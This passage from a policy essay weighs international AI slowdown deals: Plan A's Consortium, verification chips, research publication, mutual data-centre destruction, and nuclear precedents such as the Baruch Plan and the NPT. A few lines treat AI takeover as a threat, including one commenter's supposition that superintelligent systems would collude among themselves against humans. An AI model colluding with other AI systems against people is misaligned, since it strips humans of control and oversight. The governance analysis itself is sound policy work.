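Baker and colleagues think such chips could eventually give the clearest evidence, but they doubt that current ones are secure enough to withstand a determined government. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Engineers cannot repair most hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

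Rivals would also struggle to trust each other's chips. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can verify the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so Chinese inspectors could not be sure that an American chip contained no hidden function. New security features would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips. Separate devices attached to existing equipment would be quicker, perhaps needing only several months of concentrated work.

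Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could achieve politically workable verification for a few important data centres in about a year, and that wider coverage would take one to three years of intense effort. These estimates seem optimistic, because both of their main designs depend on the neutral data centre and they concede that it is "not yet fully clear" that anyone can build one. Baker and colleagues expected in 2025 that a state could get round the technical methods until researchers made substantial progress.

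Governments that don't want to wait for verification technology could give inspectors more access instead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that is not ready. This makes an early agreement more feasible but probably also more intrusive, since without a sealed facility where data can be checked unseen, inspectors may ask to see the data itself. Work on verification before a deal would therefore help protect privacy and make the deal easier to reach.

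### Who can change the check

Even a check that works perfectly could be misused for political ends. An ordinary power meter cannot be reprogrammed to read messages, but a facility that receives readable messages and tests them with software could later test them for something else. Baker and colleagues note that the same infrastructure could be used to check compliance with many different rules. This saves states from building new equipment for every agreement, but it would also let a government search for its critics with equipment installed to detect illegal training.

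Even if the only output were a pass or a fail, the government could learn from a single "fail" that a particular conversation contained forbidden political opinions.

The designers are most concerned about the secrets of governments and companies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, whose researchers led the work by Harack and colleagues, says an ideal scheme would show one party that another is following the rules while keeping both parties' most important secrets safe. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) suggests that new tools could spare states and firms from exposing their secrets. Users are not parties to the agreement. Baker and colleagues also want to protect individuals' privacy, but most of their safeguards rely on the inspecting and inspected sides checking each other. If both governments wanted a change that they could use on their own citizens, neither would have much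 reason to resist it, as with Plan A's privacy rule.

When chips record their own use, whoever approves their software has power over what every chip records. Today this is usually the manufacturer, but Baker and colleagues say it may be possible to transfer the authority to an inspector chosen by the parties. Engineers could also design chips that slow down unless they receive regular permission to continue, which would let whoever grants permission restrict the chips' use as well as check it. To limit abuse, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Governments could apply the same rule to changes in the tests.

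Secrecy makes those changes harder to police. Inspectors want to hide some details of their tests so that operators cannot prepare for them, but then operators cannot be sure what a test actually checks. Harack and colleagues call this the "Who watches the watchers?" problem. They suggest developing public tests, whose purpose everyone can examine, to check the secret ones, but leave open whether this would work. Governments could also publish the hash of every approved version of the software, so that outsiders would at least know when it had changed.

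Publication would not stop a change that both governments supported. To stop one, someone independent of them, such as a court, would need the power to refuse it. Cryptography can require several signatures before a computer accepts an instruction, but people must still decide who should hold the keys. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examines a system in which several parties would have to approve a training run before it starts. It finds that no prototype exists, and that nobody has settled how to choose the signatories or what should happen when one of them does not respond.

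## Plan A and who decides what is allowed

Plan A would let the United States and China each switch off the other's data centres, but it would not set up a global regulator. The governments that join would form a group called the Consortium. Each would regulate its own companies, and the others could see its rules and the research they govern. The others could also press for a ban on anything they consider dangerous.

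The AI Futures Project wants this arrangement to prevent a dictatorship as well as a loss of control over AI. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander describes the danger as one company winning the race and perhaps earning most of what the world now pays for labour. The company's government might then seize it or gradually merge with it. Under Plan A, all companies would work under the same rising ceiling, and middle powers (countries such as Canada, Japan or Brazil) would receive a share of computing power in return for joining.

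In the plan's forecast for 2035, about ten companies have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. If the ten include the leader, its share of their combined compute could be at most

1 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.25) ≈ 0.31, or 31 percent.

No single company would dominate such an industry. But under the forecast, the ten companies could come from as few as three countries, so nine of them could still be American or Chinese.

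### Publishing the research

Companies would do their AI research in data centres separate from the ones that serve customers. American and Chinese monitors would make sure the companies logged their work there, and the public could read nearly all of it, including training code and experimental results. Anyone could rent computing power in these centres and run experiments on unfinished models. The finished models' weights and much of the training data would stay secret, even from the companies' own researchers.

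To stop weights from leaking out with the research, the plan would limit all outgoing data to about one megabyte a second and auction the right to send it. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would need

2 × 10^12 bytes ÷ 10^6 bytes per second = 2 million seconds, or 23 days

to get out, even if the thieves had the whole connection to themselves. A public database would keep a copy of everything they sent.

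Publication would spread power because a leading company's main advantage is its secret methods. Once these are public, a rival with enough money can buy chips and train a comparable model. National regulators could also coordinate without a central office, since each would see what the others allowed.

A researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* how hard it is to judge AI companies from outside today. For a recent report on risks at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, METR had to justify every question in advance and couldn't simply ask the companies to describe their training in detail. The companies could redact what they shared, and for months only a small group within METR could discuss the answers. A friend of the researcher compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked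 doors instead of looking at the blueprints.

The same researcher calls full publication "a very tall order". The American government would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up trade secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The researcher expects governments will probably have to settle for a more limited system of outside audits.

Publishing research would also help anyone running a covert project, so Plan A compares three levels of openness. Under total research transparency, its preferred option, almost everyone can see the research. Under filtered transparency, selected researchers and auditors work inside a sealed site and send out redacted reports. Under algorithmic security, the same people work inside the site but send out almost nothing, perhaps only a periodic yes or no.

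One co-author estimates how much progress would reach covert projects in each case. He assumes that half of AI progress comes from algorithms and data and half from the computing power spent on training, which a thief could obtain by stealing the weights:

progress leaked = 0.5 × share of algorithms and data leaked + 0.5 × share of weights leaked

For total research transparency, this gives 0.5 × 67 + 0.5 × 10 = 38.5 percent.

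| Level of openness | Algorithms and data leaked | Weights leaked | All progress leaked | Safety information available to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

The last column weights information by its importance to safety decisions. All the figures are rough guesses, and the authors say they are not security experts. They prefer total transparency because they fear bad regulation more than covert projects. Someone who feared covert projects more could use the same table to argue for secrecy.

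Spreading power also largely means leaking progress. A published algorithm that helps a company in Brazil catch up will also help a hidden laboratory in China. Plan A aims to limit the damage by slowing the discovery of new algorithms and leaving hidden projects with too few chips to use them.

### Bargaining in the Consortium

Governments learn from publication what companies are doing, but somebody still has to decide what to allow. In the scenario's 2031 example, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Such AI could be very valuable, but regulators could no longer rely on tests done before release. Chinese regulators want to allow the research, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and after they bargain and threaten each other, Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

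The scenario generalises from this, so that governments everywhere end up banning any practice that a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is not a decision procedure. Countries usually sign agreements to narrow what they can fight about. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a procedure for settling disputes so that the stronger country does not simply get its way. Plan A has detailed arrangements for destroying data centres but almost none for settling a dispute before it reaches that point.

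The critic doubts that this gap would be easy to fill. If only the United States and China vote, nobody can break a tie. If other countries vote too, both powers risk being outvoted, which neither is likely to accept. The Consortium also makes many consequential decisions in the scenario, such as pausing AI development at one point and requiring that publicly released AI systems be bad at AI research. The critic sees little reason to expect bargaining between powerful governments to produce such wise choices.

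Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to impose and still thought they had chosen well. He invited the critic to propose something better, and argued that publication and the threat to data centres would be better than the present situation even if governments had to improvise their way through each dispute. He may be right about that, but a government deciding whether to sign would still want to know how a dispute could be decided against it and what would happen if it was.

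The outcome would also depend on what counts as clout. If it meant a country's share of AI compute, the United States would have 35 percent in the scenario's 2040, China 20 percent and everyone else 45 percent. Together the two powers could outvote the rest of the world, but neither would have a majority without allies. Bargaining strength also depends on what each side would have left if talks failed, and on that measure the United States would be far ahead.

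This fails Buchanan and Keohane's test of integrity because the Consortium's members would have few professed rules to follow. Institutions more often fail it by breaking the rules they profess. The plan does better on public justification, because scientists and companies would debate the evidence openly, although the two presidents could then ignore that evidence when they talk by phone.

### The power to cripple a rival

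Mutually assured compute destruction addresses a danger that Plan A creates. The plan slows progress on algorithms but lets companies build far more data centres. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay from the research group Forethought, compares this to filling a city with firewood with a fire outside the gates. If the deal collapsed, companies could use that hardware in an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI at an accelerating rate.

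According to the essay, the world's AI compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster.

| Year the deal collapses | Growth in compute | Speed-up | Length of an explosion that would otherwise take a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100-fold | 5² = 25 | About 15 days |
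| 2040 | 10,000-fold | 5⁴ = 625 | About 14 hours |

Plan A would therefore make the new hardware easy to destroy. American chips would stop working unless China kept sending them encrypted messages, and Chinese chips would depend on the United States in the same way. American companies would build their new data centres in Mongolia, and Chinese companies would build theirs in Canada. Each country's sites would be too close to its rival to defend, so it would destroy them if the rival tried to seize them. Each side would also keep an agreed reserve of chips in "cold storage", outside this arrangement, to use if the deal failed.

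Critics disagree about whether governments would use this power too readily or not at all. The critic on LessWrong fears that China might trigger the destruction if its economy depended less on AI than America's did, because it would lose less. An unstable president might trigger it over an unrelated quarrel. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, but the evidence of a dangerous AI project might be the conflicting opinions of a panel of experts. Friedman adds in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that leaving valuable data centres exposed could encourage a government to strike first during a false alarm.

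Forethought worries more that nobody would act against a violation. If American officials broke the AI deal, Chinese officials might hold back for fear of retaliation, as in nuclear deterrence, which would let the violation continue. China would have to destroy chip factories and robots too, because otherwise the United States could soon rebuild. American retaliation would then destroy most of China's own physical economy.

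Both fears could be justified. A government might be willing to cripple its rival during a war, yet hesitate to act on ambiguous evidence about a training run. The switches would then give both powers enormous leverage in other disputes but be least reliable for enforcing the cap.

Forethought suggests that governments could eventually program highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres as soon as they detected a violation, without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but if the systems made a mistake, they would destroy much of the world economy before any official could stop them.

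Another way to reduce the danger is to stop building chips and let capability rise slowly through better algorithms. Forethought tentatively prefers this as a starting point. Governments could add hardware later if needed, but would find it very hard to demolish data centres that people already relied on. However, algorithms leak more easily than hardware, so governments would have to keep more research secret, which would weaken Plan A's main method of spreading power.

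### Whom the deal would favour

The reserve chips would preserve the balance that existed before the deal. Forethought gives the shares of compute in the scenario, which can be set beside a recent estimate from *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), an Oxford report:

| | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025, Oxford estimate | 75% | 15% | 10% |
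| Plan A in 2040, while the deal lasts | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Plan A's reserves, if the deal fails | 80% | 8% | 12% |

The United States would have less than twice as much compute as China while the deal lasted, but the ratio would return to ten to one if it failed. The rest of the world would gain the most from the deal and lose the most from its collapse, although the power to end it would be mainly in American and Chinese hands.

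*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* by Mowshowitz reports that two commentators, Yishan and Prakash, think China would refuse any deal that kept it behind. Yishan suggests China might accept equality, but Mowshowitz doubts that even a wise and cooperative American government could offer this without getting a great deal in return. If Yishan is right, there may be no terms both sides would accept. But Mowshowitz points out that many past agreements looked impossible until the pressure became strong enough.

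Friedman thinks the plan would run into the same problem in Washington. Access to American algorithms and time to catch up would attract China, but American politicians would find these terms the hardest to accept. He also thinks Chinese leaders could understand the dangers of AI and still prefer weaker systems under their own control to joining a group that inspected their military research.

Forethought has the opposite worry to Yishan and Prakash, that if a deal collapsed, China might win the race that followed even with fewer chips in reserve. By then, China would know the best algorithms and probably have the best chip technology, and it already has an industrial advantage over the United States. If governments failed to destroy the new data centres, it would also have far more chips than before. Forethought thinks a decisive Chinese victory would probably make one person dictator of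 the world, but it still considers this a smaller danger than the AI takeover that Plan A might prevent. A reader commenting on Forethought's essay called for research into a deal that would preserve the present balance, a kind of deal that Yishan and Prakash expect China to reject.

Plan A would therefore let the United States return to its old lead in chips as a fallback, but it would equalise knowledge permanently, because China would keep whatever it had learned. Whether this suits China depends on how far behind it expects to be without a deal. The critic on LessWrong estimates the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and doubts that Chinese leaders consider it fatal. Kokotajlo concedes that China would have less reason to sign if it were catching up, but says the United States would then have more reason to.

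### The neighbouring plan

Even if the two governments reached a deal, they might not carry out the parts that share power with everyone else. The LessWrong commenter who expected them to drop zero data retention would expect this too, because every plan to share power can be changed slightly so that whoever carries it out keeps the power.

The commenter compares trust in the original plan to some people's hope that, if several superintelligent systems with different goals appeared, some might side with humans against the others. The commenter thinks the systems would be more likely to reach an agreement among themselves and leave humans with nothing. Rival governments that controlled all the advanced AI could do the same to their citizens.

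Alexander concedes a version of the argument when he worries about a government that bans open-weight models but does not require publication. Plan A makes this easier by treating publication as optional. One of its authors has said that the plan is compatible with less than total research transparency. That flexibility makes a deal more likely, but it also gives governments an excuse to leave out the part that would most help other companies catch up.

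The argument is stronger for some parts of the plan than for others. It depends on who would lose if the two governments dropped a particular promise, and whether those people could resist:

| Part of the plan | Who would lose without it | How they could resist |
|---|---|---|
| American and Chinese inspection of each other's research | The other government | Leave the deal or switch off data centres |
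| A role for Congress in setting the pace of AI | Congress | Refuse to pass laws or provide money |
| Compute for middle powers | Middle powers | Withhold chips or chip-making equipment, if they produce any |
| Publication of research | Scientists, smaller companies and the public | Protest, sue or vote, where their country allows it |

Friedman points out that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own interests and bargaining power, which the plan treats as a side issue. The United States and China could not easily cheat the countries that supply their chips. Brazil has no comparable leverage, and people in China have very little. The neighbouring-plan argument is therefore most convincing about promises to the public and to weaker countries, and least convincing about promises the two governments make to each other.

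Kokotajlo replied that concentration of power comes in degrees. He agreed that advanced AI concentrates power by default, but said that a group of governments would be much less bad than one global dictator, especially if publication helped some of them remain real democracies. The critic doubts that democracies other than the United States would have much say, because China would not want them to outvote it. Even so, two rival governments would leave people more freedom than one dictator would, because each has reason to expose the other's abuses and people may be able to escape from one to the other. Kokotajlo's reply does not show that power would be shared more widely than between those two governments.

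Even the indefinite halt that the commenter sees as the only way out needs enforcers, such as the two-member Council in the MIRI agreement. If the enforcers secretly agreed to let each other continue with military AI, the halt would bind everyone except them.

### Switches that spare their owners

Mowshowitz also quotes Buterin, who thinks people pay too little attention to the differences between kinds of "pause button". Buterin says that Plan A's threat to data centres, if it works, lets any one of two to five actors trigger a "global compute winter". He considers this much better than a system in which one to five actors could cut off people they disliked while exempting themselves.

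An actor with an exemption gains an advantage over everyone else each time it uses the switch. It can punish a small company or a foreign critic while losing almost nothing itself. An actor that must also stop its own data centres has a strong reason to use the switch only against something worse than losing them.

Plan A would only partly fit Buterin's description. China's switch would stop American data centres, and Chinese ones would stop only if the United States retaliated. The reserves would also protect their owners to different degrees. An American president who set off the whole exchange of shutdowns would lose a great deal of computing power but end up with ten times as much as China.

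Smaller countries would have even less protection. If the American and Chinese switches also worked on chips in Brazil, either power could stop Brazil's AI companies, and Brazil could do nothing comparable in return. For Brazil, this would be the selective kind of switch that Buterin warns against. The Consortium could reduce the danger by requiring several countries to approve any shutdown outside the United States and China, but both powers would have to agree to that limit.

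The arrangement would become more complicated as other countries caught up. Forethought considers a Europe with frontier AI, where some data centres might be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States would have to rely on China to destroy some of them if Europe broke the deal, and could not stop China and Europe from breaking it together. Spreading advanced AI to more countries would make it harder for any one of them to dominate, but would also make the cap harder to enforce.

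### Consent, accountability and results

The offer of compute gives middle powers a better reason to join than the fear of attack, one of the incentives in the MIRI agreement. But they would be accepting rules written mostly by the United States and China. Friedman complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than as sovereign countries with their own politics. One person Mowshowitz quotes could not imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres there, particularly if the reason was that Canada was a soft target. Mowshowitz does not think getting voters to agree would be especially hard if Canada earned enough from the data centres.

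Consent would mean more if these countries had a real alternative. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that middle powers could build frontier AI together and need to do so to protect their sovereignty and democratic values. If they succeeded, they could bargain with the Consortium over its rules, whereas a country without advanced AI of its own might have to accept whatever compute it was offered.

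Plan A is much stronger on accountability than the MIRI agreement, at least in the information it would give the public. Plan A points out that the American government can already use export controls to block a model's release, and that outsiders often cannot tell whether the model was really more dangerous than its competitors. If the research were public, courts, legislators and rival companies could judge such a decision themselves, but they would still have no agreed standards for doing so, and only some of them could punish a bad decision. American voters could remove their president, but Chinese citizens have no such power over their leaders, and a Brazilian company would have no court in which to challenge a ban agreed on by the two governments.

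One co-author puts the chance of a great future at 95 percent if governments carry out Plan A well for ten years, 50 percent if they simply enforce harsh compute caps for the same period, and 20 percent with no slowdown. These are personal guesses, but they imply that 45 of the 75 percentage points gained would come from good detailed decisions about what to allow and how to use the time. Plan A leaves the procedure for making those decisions almost entirely open.

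The benefits would also depend on the deal lasting. According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project itself estimates a roughly 48 percent chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman would begin with narrower obligations, limited inspections and third parties to settle disputes, backed by domestic laws that could survive a change of leader. Governments would then have some experience of resolving disagreements before they gave each other the power to shut down their economies. But they might not have time for a gradual approach if superintelligence is as close as the AI Futures Project believes.

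## Nuclear control as a precedent for one authority and two classes of state

In 1946 the United States proposed a single international authority to run the dangerous parts of nuclear energy, and the Soviet Union refused. In 1968 governments settled for a treaty that allows five states to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other member. People planning an AI slowdown draw on this history. The preamble of the draft treaty accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* invokes earlier arms control and non-proliferation agreements, and Scher and colleagues cite nuclear secrecy laws and attacks on nuclear sites as precedents.

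### The Baruch Plan

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, expected the American and British lead in atomic weapons to last at most three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. After that, they thought, only an international agreement against secret research and surprise attack could keep anyone safe. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer developed this idea into a detailed plan in a March 1946 report. The encyclopedia article *Baruch Plan* describes the body he proposed as the "sole owner" of atomic technology. Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the official version of the plan on 14 June.

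In his speech, which appears in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an International Atomic Development Authority with four main powers:

- It would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security, including all plants that made bomb material in dangerous quantities.
- It would bring the world's uranium and thorium under its control.
- It would license and inspect everything else, such as research reactors and some power production.
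- It alone could do research on nuclear explosives, so that it would always know more than anyone trying to cheat.

Giving the Authority sole legal ownership of dangerous plants would have made inspection much simpler, because inspectors who found anyone else running one would not have had to work out what it was for. Most AI plans leave data centres with companies, so inspectors have to establish what the chips are doing. A single owner would remove much of that work, and much of the surveillance it requires, but would concentrate far more power in one institution. Planners who try to satisfy critics of surveillance may therefore strengthen the objection to concentrated authority.

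Baruch also wanted violations punished swiftly. He estimated that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a penalty, but Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a country that broke its promise not to develop or use atomic energy for destructive purposes.

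The United States would keep its weapons until the control system was working and the penalties were in place. It would then stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and hand over what it knew about producing them. The charter would set out the stages of the plan.

### Why the Soviet Union refused

In June 1946 the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with a treaty that would first ban atomic weapons and require their destruction within three months, and leave the details of control until later. On 24 July he rejected the American plan. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), which tells the story from the Soviet side, stresses that the new authority would not answer to the Security Council and would decide by majority vote, when the United States clearly had the majority.

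The Soviet government was right that most members would vote with the United States. In December, ten of the commission's 12 members voted to endorse a report based on the American proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. A Soviet leader who accepted the plan would have had to let foreign officials survey the country's uranium and take over its most important nuclear plants. The United States would have kept its bombs until the new system, in which it could count on a majority, was working. American scientists would still have known how to build bombs after the last one was gone.

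The American position was also reasonable, because if the United States had destroyed its bombs first, it would have had to trust a closed dictatorship to honour a ban that nobody could yet check. Each side wanted the other to take the greater risk during the transition.

Better terms might not have produced a deal. Documents in UMD Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Soviet scientists tested one four years later, about when Bush and Conant had expected the American lead to end. Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) calls the plan revolutionary and a failure.

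The two detailed AI plans avoid part of Baruch's problem because the United States and China would stop or slow down together, so neither would have to trust the other to disarm later. The MIRI agreement also gives China the veto that Baruch would have denied the Soviet Union. With a veto, however, a founding member could block a finding that it had cheated, which Baruch refused to allow.

### A single developer for AI

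The AI proposal closest to Baruch's is *A Narrow Path*, published in October 2024 by ControlAI, a nonprofit directed by Andrea Miotti. Governments would first prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, then set up international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between states. Finally, scientists would develop "transformative" AI, which could bring enormous economic and scientific gains but would stay under human control. An international laboratory called GUARD would do the most advanced work. One reader on LessWrong described the idea as a Manhattan Project for AI with more attention to long-term stability and "a ban on competitors".

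In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti gives two reasons for the figure of 20 years. Planners can test each measure against a definite number, and governments need a long time to build institutions. He expects most labour to be automated in the meantime, even without superintelligence.

ControlAI's plan contains some protection against capture. It calls for countries to coordinate their response, because ControlAI considers unilateral action dangerous. Stable institutions would be in place before the most powerful permitted systems were built, so the plan's laboratory, GUARD, would not begin as one country's project with international oversight added later. The ban on superintelligence would also limit what anyone could gain by taking over GUARD.

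If GUARD alone had AI that could transform the world economy, the people who decided how to share it would still gain a great deal, because every government would depend on them. Baruch wanted to spread the Authority's plants and stockpiles around the world, partly so that no country would have them all on its territory. Spreading data centres would give weaker protection, because a government that seized one could copy the finished model in hours, whereas a government that seized a nuclear plant would still need months to make a bomb.

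The podcast's host told Miotti that some people would rather risk superintelligence than accept an institution able to control what everyone on earth may develop. Miotti answered that people are already forbidden to build nuclear or biological weapons in their backyards, and that hardly anyone considers this totalitarian. He accepted the trade-offs, but thought that a world in which anyone could develop superintelligence would be too unstable to last.

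Miotti's argument about backyards is a good defence of the ban, but it does not justify giving one laboratory a monopoly. Laws against private nuclear weapons leave the weapons with governments, and the dispute over nuclear control has been about which governments should have them.

One LessWrong reader of the plan wanted GUARD to sell shares and subscriptions, as AI companies do. This might win over the industry, but it would give a monopolist a reason to raise prices and resist competition. Another reader noted that AI developers and computing providers might hesitate to shut down their own models in an emergency. This reader suggested giving a regulator the off switch and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly.

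The plan would also rely on national regulators. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a study of how the proposed treaties might fail, argues that regulatory capture is normal in China. In 2020, for example, China's securities regulator blocked the stock market launch of the financial company Ant Group at the last minute, after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulation and alarmed the central authorities. An AI regulator in Beijing might also be independent only on paper, in which case international officials who relied on it would in effect be relying on the Chinese leadership.

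Other proposals try to keep the central body weaker. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends strict oversight above a compute threshold by a network of national AI safety institutes. Many developers could still exist under such a treaty. *AGI Governance through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* would concentrate most frontier compute in a few secure facilities under an international organisation, but member states could also halt dangerous work, using shared off-switches or, in extreme cases, acting alone. The proposal presents this power as a guard against tyranny by the organisation. It might restrain a runaway bureaucracy, but only a few powerful countries could credibly threaten to act alone, so smaller members would depend on them for protection.

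### Five states and everyone else

No country has handed its nuclear industry to an international owner. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, instead divides its members into nuclear-weapon states and all others. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all done so by then; China was the last, in October 1964. A country that tested its first weapon later cannot qualify unless the members amend the treaty.

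The other members received two promises in return for giving up nuclear weapons. Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards ending the nuclear arms race and towards disarmament, but sets no date for either.

| | The five nuclear-weapon states | The other members |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | May keep them while they negotiate | May never acquire them |
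| International inspection | Optional, at sites they choose | Compulsory, for all their nuclear material |
| Peaceful nuclear energy | Allowed | Allowed |
| Amendments to the treaty | Any one of the five can block them | Only members of the inspection agency's board can block them alone |

The treaty has 191 members, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026), and fewer than 3 percent of them belong to the privileged class. That count includes North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

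The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the nine nuclear-armed countries had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to an AFP report in Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Russia and the United States had 90 percent of them, or about 11,000. The world had roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s, so these two countries have cut their arsenals greatly, but they did so mainly through agreements with each other, and the last treaty limiting their strategic weapons, New START, expired in February 2026.

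The NPT does fairly well on Buchanan and Keohane's test of results. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Alliances also explain part of the low number, because countries such as Japan and Germany rely on American weapons for protection. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. An unequal agreement can evidently persuade most countries to give up a dangerous technology, at least when they expect a world full of nuclear powers to be worse.

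### India's charge of nuclear apartheid

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and five more in May 1998. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, defended the later tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (*Foreign Affairs*, 1998). He wrote that the world had created different standards of national security for different countries, "a sort of international nuclear apartheid". He asked why nuclear weapons would be dangerous in Indian hands if they made the five permanent members of the Security Council safer. He also argued that most of the northern hemisphere lived under some country's nuclear protection, while India had two nuclear-armed neighbours and no protector.

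Singh's main grievance was the indefinite extension of the NPT in 1995. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to continue it. Graham and Shaw (1998), one of whom led the American effort to secure the extension, say that concern about more states acquiring nuclear weapons contributed to the decision. Singh thought the members had made five arsenals permanently legitimate. He wrote that India could have lived with an undeclared nuclear option if they had not done so.

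This argument is partly self-interested. India had been developing its nuclear option for decades before 1995, and the last section of Singh's article, "Join the club", asserts India's status as a nuclear weapons state. He wanted India to have the privilege for as long as any state had it. In a memoir from Brookings (2016), Strobe Talbott, who negotiated with Singh for the United States after India's nuclear tests, traces the tests to a long quarrel over the rules.

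Singh was right that the extension took leverage from the weaker members. While the treaty had an end date, they could threaten not to renew it unless the five made progress on disarmament. Afterwards they could only complain at a conference every five years or leave. Under a slowdown regime with no end date, such as the MIRI agreement, weaker members would lack this leverage from the start. An end date for the whole regime might come too early, so governments could instead set one for the founders' privileges. For instance, the founders could lose their special votes after ten years unless the other members renewed them, while the cap remained in force.

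India eventually benefited from refusing to join the treaty. In 2008, under pressure from the United States, the main exporters of nuclear technology exempted India from their ban on trade with countries outside the treaty's inspection system. This gave India access to foreign reactors and fuel while it kept its weapons. A large country that stayed outside an AI agreement might expect similar treatment once it became too important to isolate, but a small country could not.

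### The review conference of 2026

Review conferences, the members' main opportunity to hold the five to their promises, have produced little recently. Diplomats from 130 countries met in New York for four weeks in 2026, and on 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that they could not agree on even an eight-page text. According to Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

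The 2026 NPT Review Conference was the third in a row to end without a final document. In 2015, the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. The last conference to adopt a final document was in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). By the end of the 2026 talks, negotiators had dropped a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START.

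Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". That may be too strong, since the treaty remains in force and the delegates still expressed general support for it. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that all three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue, and concludes that such conferences should not focus on regional issues. But the pattern is a bad sign for the MIRI agreement's review conference. A forum that needs unanimity lets members outside the inner group speak, but the most powerful members can easily block any conclusion about their own conduct.

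### From declared sites to hidden ones

The NPT's inspection system became much more intrusive after it failed. Under the agreements members signed from the early 1970s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in practice checked the nuclear material that each government had declared. Inspectors counted and weighed it, sealed containers and installed cameras. They looked for missing material at known sites but seldom looked for unreported sites.

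Iraq showed how little this could prove. Inspectors visited its Tuwaitha nuclear centre regularly in the 1980s and reported no violations, while Iraq carried out secret weapons work in other buildings there. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere, and they discovered a huge programme to enrich uranium. One of its methods used giant magnets, an approach the United States had largely abandoned after the Second World War. Foreign intelligence agencies had also missed most of the programme.

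The IAEA's members responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary supplementary agreement. Governments that sign it must report on their uranium mines, their factories for enrichment equipment and some research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces for particles of uranium or plutonium. About 140 countries now apply it.

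A similar expansion is easy to imagine for AI:

| Nuclear inspection | What inspectors check | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| From the early 1970s | Declared nuclear material | Declared chips and data centres |
| After the discovery in Iraq | Suspected secret sites | Undeclared clusters, which inspectors would trace through power records, sales and tips |
| Under the Additional Protocol | Mines, equipment factories and related research | Chip factories, network equipment and research on algorithms |

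The MIRI agreement would start near the bottom of this table, with surprise inspections, interviews and monitoring of researchers. It would immediately grant powers that nuclear inspectors gained only after a war and 27 years. If inspectors still missed a secret project, governments would demand even wider controls, perhaps a limit below 16 chips or a longer list of researchers to monitor.

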